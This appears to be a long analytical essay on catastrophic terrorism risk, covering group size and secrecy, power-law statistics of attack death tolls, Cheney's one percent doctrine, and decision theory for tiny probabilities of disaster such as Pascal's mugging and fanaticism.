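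Suppose a new tool lets two people do what used to take twenty. If each person has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of staying hidden rises from 36% to 90%. Expected harm becomes two and a half times as high, even though the weapon is no deadlier, no more people want to use it, and the police are as good as before. If each person has a 25% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of staying hidden rises from about 0.3% to 56%, nearly 180 times as high. A country with good police therefore has more to lose when an attack needs fewer people, because the difficulty of keeping a large group secret was protecting it.

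Slow plots are also easier to catch. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and his colleagues suggest that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. If each member has a 1% chance of exposing the plot every month, a two-person plot has a 21% chance of being exposed within a year, and a twenty-person plot has a 91% chance.

Smaller groups are easier to form, too. Suppose a million people have the necessary training and one in 100,000 of them, or ten people, would use it for mass murder. Ten plots are possible if each takes one person, but at most two if each takes five, and only if the ten find each other without approaching someone who reports them.

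Real groups don't behave quite like this. Members who share a house or a faith may all keep quiet, or one informant may betray them all, so the risks are not independent. A smaller group also has fewer skills, which lowers its chance of success unless something replaces the missing people. The police may also fail to act on what they hear. The Japan Times describes a villager, Seiichi Takeuchi, who began fighting Aum when it set up a base in his village in 1989, six years before the subway attack. The police were slow to respond, partly because Aum was a legally recognised religion. The anthrax letters fit Woo's remark better, since the FBI took seven years to name one man.

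### Did terrorists want mass deaths?

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, wrote that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. He argued that killing attracted attention, but killing too many people could disgust supporters and provoke a government into crushing the group. If he was right, terrorists had killed relatively few people partly by choice, and cheaper weapons would not greatly increase the number.

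Jenkins later changed his mind about some of them. As the worst attacks grew deadlier in the 1980s and 1990s, and especially after September 11, he wrote that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman attributed much of the change to religion, since someone who kills as a sacred duty may not care what the public thinks.

Aum fits the later view better, but not perfectly. It denied responsibility for its attacks, which a group seeking an audience would be unlikely to do. But its reasons for attacking when it did were more practical than its prophecies. It wanted to get rid of the judges, and it probably attacked the subway to disrupt a police raid it expected. Many terrorist groups are cautious about new methods because a failure can destroy them (Subrahmanian 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*).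 Aum was an exception, and Bleek notes that repeated failure did not deter it.

The anthrax letters fit Jenkins's original view well. The sender chose journalists and politicians, included slogans, and told some recipients to take medicine. The Justice Department suggested that Ivins wanted to revive interest in the vaccine research he had spent much of his career on. If so, he wanted to frighten people more than to kill them, and the five deaths are a poor guide to how many people a skilled attacker with worse intentions might kill.

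Such people do seem to be very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks hardly ever happen. At that rate, universities would train about a quarter of a million people in 25 years, and the letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

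The comparison is more reassuring about people with doctorates than about everyone else. A doctorate takes years of patient work under supervision, which probably puts off many violent or unstable people. If technology gave the same ability to people without that training, a larger share of them might want to misuse it.

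## The September 11 attacks and the statistics of very large attacks

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people, still the highest toll of any terrorist attack. That is about 157 deaths per hijacker, roughly twice as many as Breivik killed alone in Norway and twenty times the average for the two gunmen at Bondi Beach. The attack is the best real example of the leverage that worries Myhrvold. It is also a hard case for estimating expected harm from past events, because no terrorist attack on record in 2000 had a death toll close to it.

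### What the attack cost

The staff of the 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot cost al-Qaeda $400,000 to $500,000. The higher figure is about $170 per death. In 2002, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated the cost of clearing the site and repairing or replacing property at $21.6 billion, more than 40,000 times the cost of the plot. They estimated New York City's total loss by June 2002 at $33 billion to $36 billion, including the future earnings of those killed.

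These ratios overstate the leverage. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* leaves out the cost of the training camps because they existed independently of the plot. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the Commission staff's estimate of al-Qaeda's annual budget, about $30 million. Charging a full year of that budget to the plot gives a cost of about $10,000 per death. The figure of 19 also leaves out the planners, and the helpers in Germany and the United Arab Emirates who sent money. The hijackers were a small team that relied on a large organisation, much as the sender of the anthrax letters probably relied on a government laboratory.

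Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that the wars that followed the attacks would cost the United States about $8 trillion, more than 200 times New York's loss. That cost should be counted separately from the harm of the attacks, because the American government chose to invade Afghanistan and Iraq. Otherwise, the same attack would look hundreds of times more or less harmful depending on how the government responded. The same applies to the extra money the government spent on domestic security. The separation isn't perfect, since some terrorists hope to provoke such a response.

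### The power law

To estimate how likely another attack like September 11 is, we first need to know whether it belongs in the same group as other terrorist attacks. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) argued that it does. The paper used a database, begun by RAND and continued by the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, of 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and June 2006. These attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The deadliest was the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people and which the database counts separately from the attacks on Washington and Pennsylvania that day.

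They found that the sizes of the larger attacks followed a power law. The number of attacks that kill exactly *x* people is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is called the exponent, and the number that kill at least *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^−(α−1). They estimated α at 2.38 for attacks with 12 or more deaths, and later work rounds it to 2.4. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again.

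Clauset and colleagues show how far this is from a bell curve by imagining a country where people have the same average height as Americans but their heights follow a power law. One inhabitant would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The pattern lasted through the fall of communism and the disappearance of many terrorist groups. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, the 2005 paper that first reported it, acknowledges that the fit is less clean than for earthquakes.

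### Was September 11 a freak event?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the probability that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more. Their version of the database had 13,274 deadly attacks, 994 of which killed at least ten people. They removed the New York attack before fitting any curve. The largest remaining attack was a 2007 bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

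A simple version of the calculation takes two lines. The first gives the chance that an attack with at least ten deaths has at least 2,749, and the second gives the chance that this happens at least once in 994 attacks:

(2,749 ÷ 10)^−1.4 ≈ 0.000385, or about 1 in 2,600

1 − (1 − 0.000385)^994 ≈ 0.32

The answer depends on the exponent, which is itself an estimate. To allow for this, Clauset and Woodard used the bootstrap. They drew attacks at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until they had a new record of the same length, then fitted the curve again and recalculated the chance. They did this 10,000 times, averaged the results, and used the spread to measure the uncertainty. They also tried two other heavy-tailed curves that fall away faster at very large sizes, because they could not tell from the data which of the three was right.

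| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

"Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events" puts the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 since 1968 at 11% to 35%. The paper's threshold for a statistical outlier is about 1%, so the attack was unlikely but unremarkable. Repeating the power-law analysis with the Global Terrorism Database gave 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

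### Objections from other statisticians

The journal published six replies, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a special case. The estimated chance of an attack as large as September 11 was 9% when they used all attacks with more than ten deaths, 1% when they used only the 102 attacks with more than 50, and practically zero when they used only the 33 attacks with more than 100.

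A probability of zero is implausible for an event that happened. The last of these curves has a maximum of roughly 3,300 deaths, and nothing about terrorism suggests a limit there. There were so few attacks in the data that the range of uncertainty also included curves with no maximum. Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied in their *Rejoinder* that flexible curves are more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. They also preferred the power law because researchers had proposed explanations for it.

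But the power law also fits the largest attacks poorly. Mohler (2013) examined bombings, which Clauset and Woodard had considered the most likely type of attack to reach that size, with a 37% chance. He found that the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings departed clearly from the fitted line. When he fitted a separate line to bombings with more than 80 deaths, the estimated chance fell to about 4%. The deadliest attacks matter most for the forecast, but the fitting method gives them little weight because there are so few.

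The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data with known right answers. In two of their six tests, intervals that should have contained the true chance 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

All these calculations also treat attacks as independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Schoenberg (2013) pointed out that earthquakes come in clusters and that terrorist attacks probably do too. Gill (2013) noted that home-grown terrorism had declined in Western Europe but had appeared in Eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse. Clauset and Woodard agreed that it would be foolish to take the assumption literally over very long periods, but thought it worked well enough for the whole world over forty years.

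White (2013) used the assassinations of American presidents to show how wrong forecasts based on past rates can be. In 1864 no president had been assassinated, so a forecaster relying on history would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 relying on the previous forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was only one after 1901.

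These objections do not undermine the weaker conclusion that September 11 fits the pattern of earlier attacks well enough to need no separate explanation. The estimate of 11% to 35% is much less reliable, because reasonable choices of curve and starting point give values from almost zero to about 50%.

### The forecasts for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance that, in the ten years from 2012, another attack would kill at least 2,749 people. They gave three scenarios because they did not know how common terrorism would be.

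| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (optimistic) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (status quo) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 (pessimistic) | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The number of attacks matters more than the choice of curve. In the status quo scenario, the power law implies between two and three attacks with at least 1,000 deaths over the decade.

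Terrorism then became much more common. Zenko, in *Orlando Massacre and Global Terrorism*, uses the Global Terrorism Database to count 28 attacks in 2014 that killed more than 100 people. Clauset and Woodard's database had only 33 in the four decades to 2008, excluding September 11. If the exponent was still 2.4, 28 attacks of that size imply about 8,500 deadly attacks that year, close to the pessimistic scenario. But the Global Terrorism Database lists nearly three times as many deadly attacks as Clauset and Woodard's for roughly the same period, so 2014 probably fell between the status quo and pessimistic scenarios.

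No single attack in the decade reached 2,749 deaths by the usual counts. The closest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of military cadets at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014. Daraj's *Commemorating the Camp Speicher Massacre Committed by ISIS in Iraq* gives estimates of 1,095 to 1,700 deaths. The Hamas-led attack of October 2023, after the forecast period, killed over 1,100 people, which was also well below the threshold.

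The result depends on what counts as one attack. According to CounterVortex, the US State Department called the killing of 670 prisoners in Mosul, also in June 2014, the deadliest attack since September 11, evidently leaving out Camp Speicher. Two months later, the Islamic State attacked the Yazidis around Sinjar, and a survey published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2017 estimated that about 3,100 of them died within days. If that was a single terrorist attack, the event that Clauset and Woodard forecast took place.

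Yearly totals are no more certain. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the Institute for Economics and Peace counted nearly 10,000 terrorism deaths in Iraq and 7,512 in Nigeria in 2014. Together, these far exceed the institute's current worldwide figure for any year since 2007.

If no attack reached the threshold, the decade slightly favours the curves with thinner tails. In the status quo scenario, the chance of no such attack was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal, so the result barely distinguishes them. In the pessimistic scenario, the chances were 6% and 36%, which would favour the log-normal by six to one.

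### How the exponent changes expected harm

The exponent α also determines whether the largest attacks account for more expected deaths than all the others combined. An attack ten times as deadly is 10^(α−1) times rarer, so each tenfold range of attack sizes contributes 10 ÷ 10^(α−1), or 10^(2−α), times as many expected deaths as the range below it. This ratio is 0.4 when α is 2.4, 1 when α is 2, and about 1.6 when α is 1.8.

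The next table shows the expected deaths from 1,000 attacks that each kill at least ten people.

| Deaths per attack | Exponent 2.4 | Exponent 2.0 | Exponent 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 21,100 | 23,000 | 23,400 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8,400 | 23,000 | 37,100 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,300 | 23,000 | 58,800 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,300 | 23,000 | 93,100 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 530 | 23,000 | 147,600 |

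With an exponent of 2.4, the total stays below 35,000 deaths, or 35 per attack, no matter how many columns are added. Attacks deadlier than September 11 account for about 11% of this total, and attacks with more than 100,000 deaths for 2.5%. So if the historical pattern holds at every size, most of the expected harm comes from attacks no deadlier than September 11, which seriously weakens the argument that catastrophic terrorism should dominate our thinking.

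If the exponent is 2 or below, the average has no finite value, because the total grows without limit as we include larger attacks. In reality the number of people is finite, so the average is too, but it then depends on the largest possible attack. With an exponent of 1.8, the average attack in this group kills about 360 people if no attack can kill more than a million, and about 2,400 if an attack could kill all eight billion of us. With an exponent of 2.4, the average is about 35 in both cases.

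This is one way to make Myhrvold's argument precise. If technology doubled the number of attacks, every row of the table would double, and ordinary attacks would still contribute most to expected harm. If it lowered the exponent from 2.4 to 1.8, the bottom rows would contribute most, and analysts could no longer estimate expected harm from the attacks they had seen.

The exponent may already be near or below 2 for some kinds of attack. Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of 1.93 for the attacks recorded before 1998, which were mainly international. Clauset and colleagues counted the injured as well as the dead and found exponents of 2.02 in the rich countries of the OECD and 2.51 elsewhere. They suggested that industrial technology might make severe attacks possible, and that terrorists might choose rich countries for their worst attacks for political reasons. They saw no consistent trend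 in the exponent over time, apart from a rise after 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks.

### What might set the exponent

Clauset and colleagues proposed a simple model in which terrorists and governments compete. The longer terrorists plan, the more people they could kill, but the more likely it is that the police catch them or that they give up. If potential deaths grow exponentially with planning time and the chance that a plot survives falls exponentially, deaths per attack follow a power law. The exponent is one plus the ratio of the plots' failure rate to the growth rate of potential deaths.

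For example, if 24 out of every 25 plots fail in the time it takes a plot to become ten times as deadly, the exponent is 2.4. If 9 out of 10 fail, it is 2, and if about 5 out of 6 fail, it is 1.8. A tool would lower the exponent if it made planning quicker, or if it made plots harder to detect by letting two people do the work of twenty. Clauset and colleagues call this a toy model, and nobody has measured the rate at which plots fail or the rate at which they become deadlier.

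Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, studied a different explanation, based on how groups form, which the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues had proposed. In the model, a large, constant pool of people inclined towards terrorism can act alone or in cells. Any two cells may merge, with a probability proportional to the product of their sizes, since that is the number of possible relationships between their members. A cell may also break up into individuals. Every cell is equally likely to attack at any time, and the number of deaths it causes is proportional to its size.

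Eventually the merging and breaking up balance out. Half the people are then on their own, and the number of larger cells of size *k* is proportional to *k*^−2.5. Since deaths are proportional to cell size, attacks also have an exponent of 2.5, close to the observed 2.4. How cells break up does not affect this result. Clauset and Wiegel concluded that police who only break up cells may not change the long-run pattern, and that stopping cells from joining together or reducing the pool of recruits might work better.

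The agreement with the data is encouraging, but many other processes also produce power laws, and Clauset and Wiegel acknowledged that most of their assumptions were untested. The most important assumption here is that deaths are proportional to the size of the cell. In the study reported in *Danger Zone*, larger groups' attacks were no deadlier, which is some evidence against this assumption, although a group may contain many cells.

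Myhrvold expects technology to change this relationship between a cell's size and the number of people it kills. If deaths instead grow in proportion to *k*^*s*, where *k* is the number of people in the cell, the exponent for attacks becomes 1 + 1.5 ÷ *s*, which reaches 2 when *s* is 1.5. With that value of *s*, a cell with ten times as many members kills about 32 times as many people. If one person could kill as many as a thousand people could, the size of the cell would no longer explain the number of deaths.

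### Extrapolating to attacks that have never happened

Two thousand deadly attacks a year would include about 165 with at least ten deaths. With an exponent of 2.4, an attack that kills at least a million people would happen about once in 60,000 years. With an exponent of 2.2 it would happen once in 6,000 years, and with 1.8 once in 60. Small errors in the exponent hardly affect estimates for attacks with a hundred deaths, but they have an enormous effect on estimates for attacks so much larger than those in the data.

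Myhrvold's forecast of an attack that would kill at least 100,000 Americans implied a yearly chance of at least 6.7%. The historical curve gives about 0.04% a year for an attack of that size anywhere in the world, which is about 160 times lower. He could reply that the curve describes attacks with guns and bombs, and that he is worried about other kinds of attack. Reich and Porter make a similar point using rainfall. Ordinary thunderstorms produce most rainfall, but extreme rainfall in the southern United States comes mostly from tropical storms, so studying ordinary thunderstorms to predict extreme rainfall would be questionable.

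The mismatch can also make the curve overstate the risk. Mohler calculated that, with an exponent of 2.4, there is a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 severe attacks kills more than about 37,000 people. He doubted that an attack with knives or firearms could ever kill tens of thousands. If none could, the power law must stop holding above some death toll for those weapons, and analysts who ignore that limit will overestimate the danger from them.

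The data on unconventional weapons are a poor basis for forecasting mass death. The database that Clauset and colleagues used had only 19 chemical or biological attacks with casualties, 0.2% of the total. Their exponent for these attacks was 1.5, the lowest of any weapon type. If we extend that curve and the one for all attacks, chemical and biological attacks would outnumber all others above about 9,000 casualties. But one attack, on the Tokyo subway, accounted for nearly all the casualties in this group. Clauset and colleagues thought its recorded toll was too high, and most of the victims were injured, not killed.

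Researchers could watch for a fall in the exponent. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits exponents to two recent wars and treats a sustained trend as a possible sign that the fighting groups are changing, and short-term movements as possible noise. For terrorism as a whole, about fifty severe attacks would distinguish an exponent of 2.4 from one of 2.0, if the change affected them all. But a new weapon that only a few people had tried to use would barely move the overall exponent, even if the next attempt could kill a million people.

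## The one percent doctrine and how to weigh small chances of disaster

A government can't work out from past attacks whether the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1% or a thousand times smaller, but it still has to decide what to do. In 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney proposed a rule under which the exact figure hardly mattered.

### Cheney's rule

The journalist Ron Suskind reported the rule in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet told Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan shortly before the September 11 attacks. Cheney replied that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response." He added that the issue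 was not "our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

Cheney had a point that governments shouldn't wait for a preponderance of evidence, which means evidence that a threat is more likely than not to be real. People insure their houses against fire even though the chance of one is far below 50%. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of that happening means 1,000 expected deaths, which justifies a lot of effort.

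But in an expected value calculation, a 1% chance of disaster has only a hundredth of the weight of a certain disaster, and the harm done by the response counts too. Suppose a military strike would stop the plot but kill 5,000 people, and an investigation could find out in time whether the plot is real.

| Response | Deaths if the plot is real (1%) | Deaths if it is not (99%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
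| Do nothing | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Strike at once | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Investigate, then strike only if the plot is real | 5,000 | 0 | 50 |

Striking at once is the worst choice, five times worse than doing nothing. An official who treats the plot as certain looks only at the column for a real plot, where striking at once seems excellent and investigating seems to add nothing. Even an investigation that missed half the real plots would reduce the expected deaths to 525. Suskind complained that the doctrine separated analysis from action, and in this example the analysis saves most of the lives.

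The rule also gives officials no way to choose between threats. If they face a hundred unrelated threats with a 1% chance each, on average one is real, but the rule requires a full response to all of them. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of Suskind's book, points out that the Bush administration didn't do this. No government could, so officials must have used some other way to choose which unlikely threats to act on.

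### The cost of a false alarm

Suskind thought the doctrine framed American decisions for years. The most harmful was the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which the government justified by warning that Saddam Hussein might give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda. He had no such weapons and was not allied with al-Qaeda. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen writes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (CTC Sentinel, 2026) that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. *Blood and Treasure*, a paper from the Costs of War project, puts the cost to the American government of its wars in Iraq and Syria at $2.89 trillion, including veterans' care through 2050.

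Counting only the war deaths in Bergen's figure, and assuming the war was certain to remove the danger, a 1% chance of an attack would have justified the war only if the attack would have killed more than 20 million people. An attack that killed 100,000 would not have justified the war even if the attack had been certain. A full account would also include the other effects of ending Saddam's rule, good and bad. One bad effect was that some of his former officials allied with al-Qaeda members to form al-Qaeda in Iraq, which used crude chemical weapons. Bergen concludes that the war produced the combination of enemies and weapons it was meant to prevent.

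The Iraq war is an imperfect test of Cheney's rule, because American officials did not think they were acting on a 1% chance. A presidential commission that reviewed the intelligence found that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. So the main error was in estimating the probability. But the rule makes this kind of error more dangerous, because a government that will act on a 1% chance has little reason to check whether a higher estimate is right.

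Bergen also explains why officials were so afraid. September 11 had surprised them despite repeated CIA warnings, and the anthrax letters a few weeks later seemed to show that terrorists already had biological weapons. Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The FBI eventually blamed the letters on an American government scientist, and nothing came of the Pakistani scientists' meeting with bin Laden. Bergen thinks bin Laden's claim to have the material for a bomb was almost certainly false.

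### Why Bergen is more worried now

Bergen's review of the years since 2001 mostly supports the sceptics. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the explosions, not the chemical, killed people. Islamist militants in Britain, Germany and India tried to make a poison, but none managed to use it. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

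Bergen nevertheless thinks artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists do things earlier militants could not. He notes that many terrorists are well educated. In 2006 he and Swati Pandey studied 79 people responsible for five major jihadist attacks and found that more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. He also cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which had used AI to plan attacks and received training in it from the Islamic State. He thinks the current alarm is more credible than the one before the Iraq war because it comes from leaders of the AI industry, such as Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, rather than politicians.

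This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a much deadlier attack is close. Engineering was the most common subject among the educated terrorists, and it is poor preparation for biology. Boko Haram used AI for conventional attacks, and Bergen says that terrorists usually keep to methods they know will work. The leaders of AI companies know their products well, but they aren't experts on terrorists, and they may gain from making the technology sound powerful. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". That is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't help estimate the probability, and Bergen doesn't offer an estimate.

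### Probability neglect and precaution

Cheney's rule resembles a common mistake that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. When a possible outcome provokes strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and forget how unlikely it is. In an experiment described in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), people named the payment they would want for risking a painful but harmless electric shock. They wanted the same amount whether the chance of a shock was 1% or 100%. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that terrorists exploit this habit, which lets them produce far more fear than the expected harm would justify. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) reports that Sunstein and Zeckhauser list the Iraq war among excessive responses to very unlikely risks, though they reach no conclusion about what the government should have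 done.

People can also treat a small chance of disaster as no chance at all. *In Defense of Fanaticism*, by the philosopher Wilkinson (2022), cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The same small chance can therefore seem like a certainty or like nothing, depending on how vividly people imagine the result. Sunstein worries about both errors, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article in The New Republic, he suggests that vivid reminders of past disasters can make people take neglected dangers seriously.

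The strong precautionary principle requires governments to prevent anything that might cause serious harm. Sunstein rejects it because precautions can cause serious harm too, so the principle would have required the American government both to invade Iraq and to stay out. He instead proposes a narrower principle for catastrophes. Officials should count the full expected harm of a catastrophe even if it is unlikely, and may pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can estimate the probabilities at all, officials may sometimes choose the policy with the least bad worst case.

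Suppose one policy will kill 1,000 people, while another will probably kill nobody but might kill a million. Officials who know nothing about the odds can reasonably choose the first. If they learn that the chance of a million deaths is one in a million, the second policy has an expected toll of one death and is much better. Choosing by the worst case therefore makes sense only when officials can't estimate the odds even roughly.

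The American judge Richard Posner was more confident that officials could make such estimates. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), he argued that governments neglect unlikely disasters, partly because politicians get little credit for preventing something that would probably not have happened while they were in office. He put a deliberately low price of $600 trillion on human extinction and suggested working backwards from what governments spend to the probability they are assuming. If a government will spend no more than $6 million a year to remove a risk of extinction, it is acting as if the yearly chance were no higher than one in 100 million. This method exposes a government's hidden assumptions, but it can't show whether they are right. Posner also weighed lost civil liberties against the lives saved, and was willing to accept some loss of liberty.

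### The dismal theorem

Posner's method works only if the expected loss is finite. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that it may not be. He was writing about climate change, but his argument, known as the dismal theorem, applies to any danger whose worst cases are poorly understood.

Weitzman started from the common assumption that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. In one standard version, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their income, and 10,000 times as much to those who have lost 99%. Suppose the probabilities of such losses fall more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises.

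| Income left after the disaster | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Each worse disaster adds more to the total than the last, so the total has no limit, just as average deaths per attack have no limit when the power-law exponent is 2 or below. Taken literally, the result means people today should give up almost everything they have to pass a little more on to that future. Weitzman argued that limited data make such heavy tails hard to avoid, because analysts who have never seen the worst cases can't rule them out.

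William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied the same year that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra dollar must grow without limit as people approach ruin. A society with those preferences would pay almost any amount to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, and no real society behaves like this. He also pointed out that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

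Nordhaus is right that an infinite answer reflects the assumptions more than the danger. But Weitzman's weaker point still holds. Assuming a limit to the possible loss makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is set. The same is true for terrorism when the exponent is low.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Even without heavy tails, multiplying tiny chances by enormous harms can give absurd advice. One example is "Pascal's mugging", which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2009. In one version, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that he will otherwise use magic to kill 10^30 people in another universe. If you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10^20, the expected harm of refusing is ten billion deaths. If you think the chance is lower, he can threaten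 more people.

Philosophers call the general view behind this advice fanaticism. As Wilkinson defines it, any nonzero chance of a benefit, however small, is better than a certain benefit if the uncertain benefit is large enough. For example, a donor could use $2,000 to save one life for certain, or to fund research that almost certainly won't work but might create a vast number of happy lives. Under fanaticism, the donor should fund the research if that number is large enough.

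Many people think this shows that fanaticism is false, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is surprisingly hard to avoid. In its example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. If you accept, he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. Each swap seems sensible because it multiplies the reward by ten and hardly changes the odds. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of an unimaginably long life is less than one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

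Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. A reckless theory, their term for one that leads to fanaticism, implies that one should take every swap. Under a timid theory, a vastly larger reward is sometimes not worth a tiny drop in the probability of getting it. Under the third kind of theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. A parallel argument applies to harms, where a reckless person would accept a certain disaster to avoid a minuscule chance of a sufficiently large one.

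Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, citing mock jurors who were as likely to convict when the evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let present choices depend on events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Russell replied in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) that the general principles behind this kind of argument conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions support it. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the argument against that reply.

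Recklessness also has problems. Suppose a gamble offers a one in two chance of 2 units of value, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but every actual prize is finite. Someone maximising expected value would therefore swap any prize they won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either allows gambles like this or breaks an even more obvious rule.

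The puzzle only works with far more people than are alive today. If the devil started with one certain death and multiplied the deaths by ten at each step, he would run out of living people at the tenth step, when the probability was still about 99%. If only the eight billion people alive today count, and each death counts equally, a chance of disaster below one in eight billion can never outweigh one certain death. Fanaticism becomes a practical issue mainly for people who also count the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

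### Four ways out

The simplest way to dismiss the mugger is to ignore any chance below a cut-off, such as one in 100,000, but the result then depends on how people describe the danger. A 1% chance of an attack on some city is above the cut-off. If 2,000 cities are equally likely to be the target, the chance for each is one in 200,000, and officials who considered the cities one by one would ignore the whole danger. The period matters too, since a yearly chance of one in 200,000 becomes about one in 4,000 over fifty years, which is above the cut-off.

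Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which adds up the chances of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one before applying the cut-off. This solves the problem of the cities, but it makes unreasonable trade-offs near the cut-off. A danger to billions whose probability is just below the cut-off counts only as a tie-breaker, so a danger to one person whose probability is just above it takes priority.

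Capping the harm also stops the mugger, because he can no longer keep raising the stakes. But if the cap is a million deaths, an attack that kills a billion people counts as no worse than one that kills a million, and nobody would have a reason to reduce the toll from a billion to a million. A gradual limit has the same defect in a milder form. Beckstead and Thomas add that if the cap applies to the total value in the universe, the importance of helping people here may depend on what has happened in distant galaxies. A cap at the present world population avoids most of these problems, but only by giving no weight to future generations.

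Risk aversion usually makes people give more weight to small chances of disaster, though it can make them give less weight to small chances of a prize, since a cautious person prefers a sure gain. A risk-averse person might pay $1,200 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100,000, even though the expected loss is $1,000. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, cautious people may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Cheney's rule is the extreme case, in which a 1% chance is treated as a certainty. To ignore small chances of disaster, people would have to seek risk, and they would have to be more willing to gamble on larger disasters, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially implausible.

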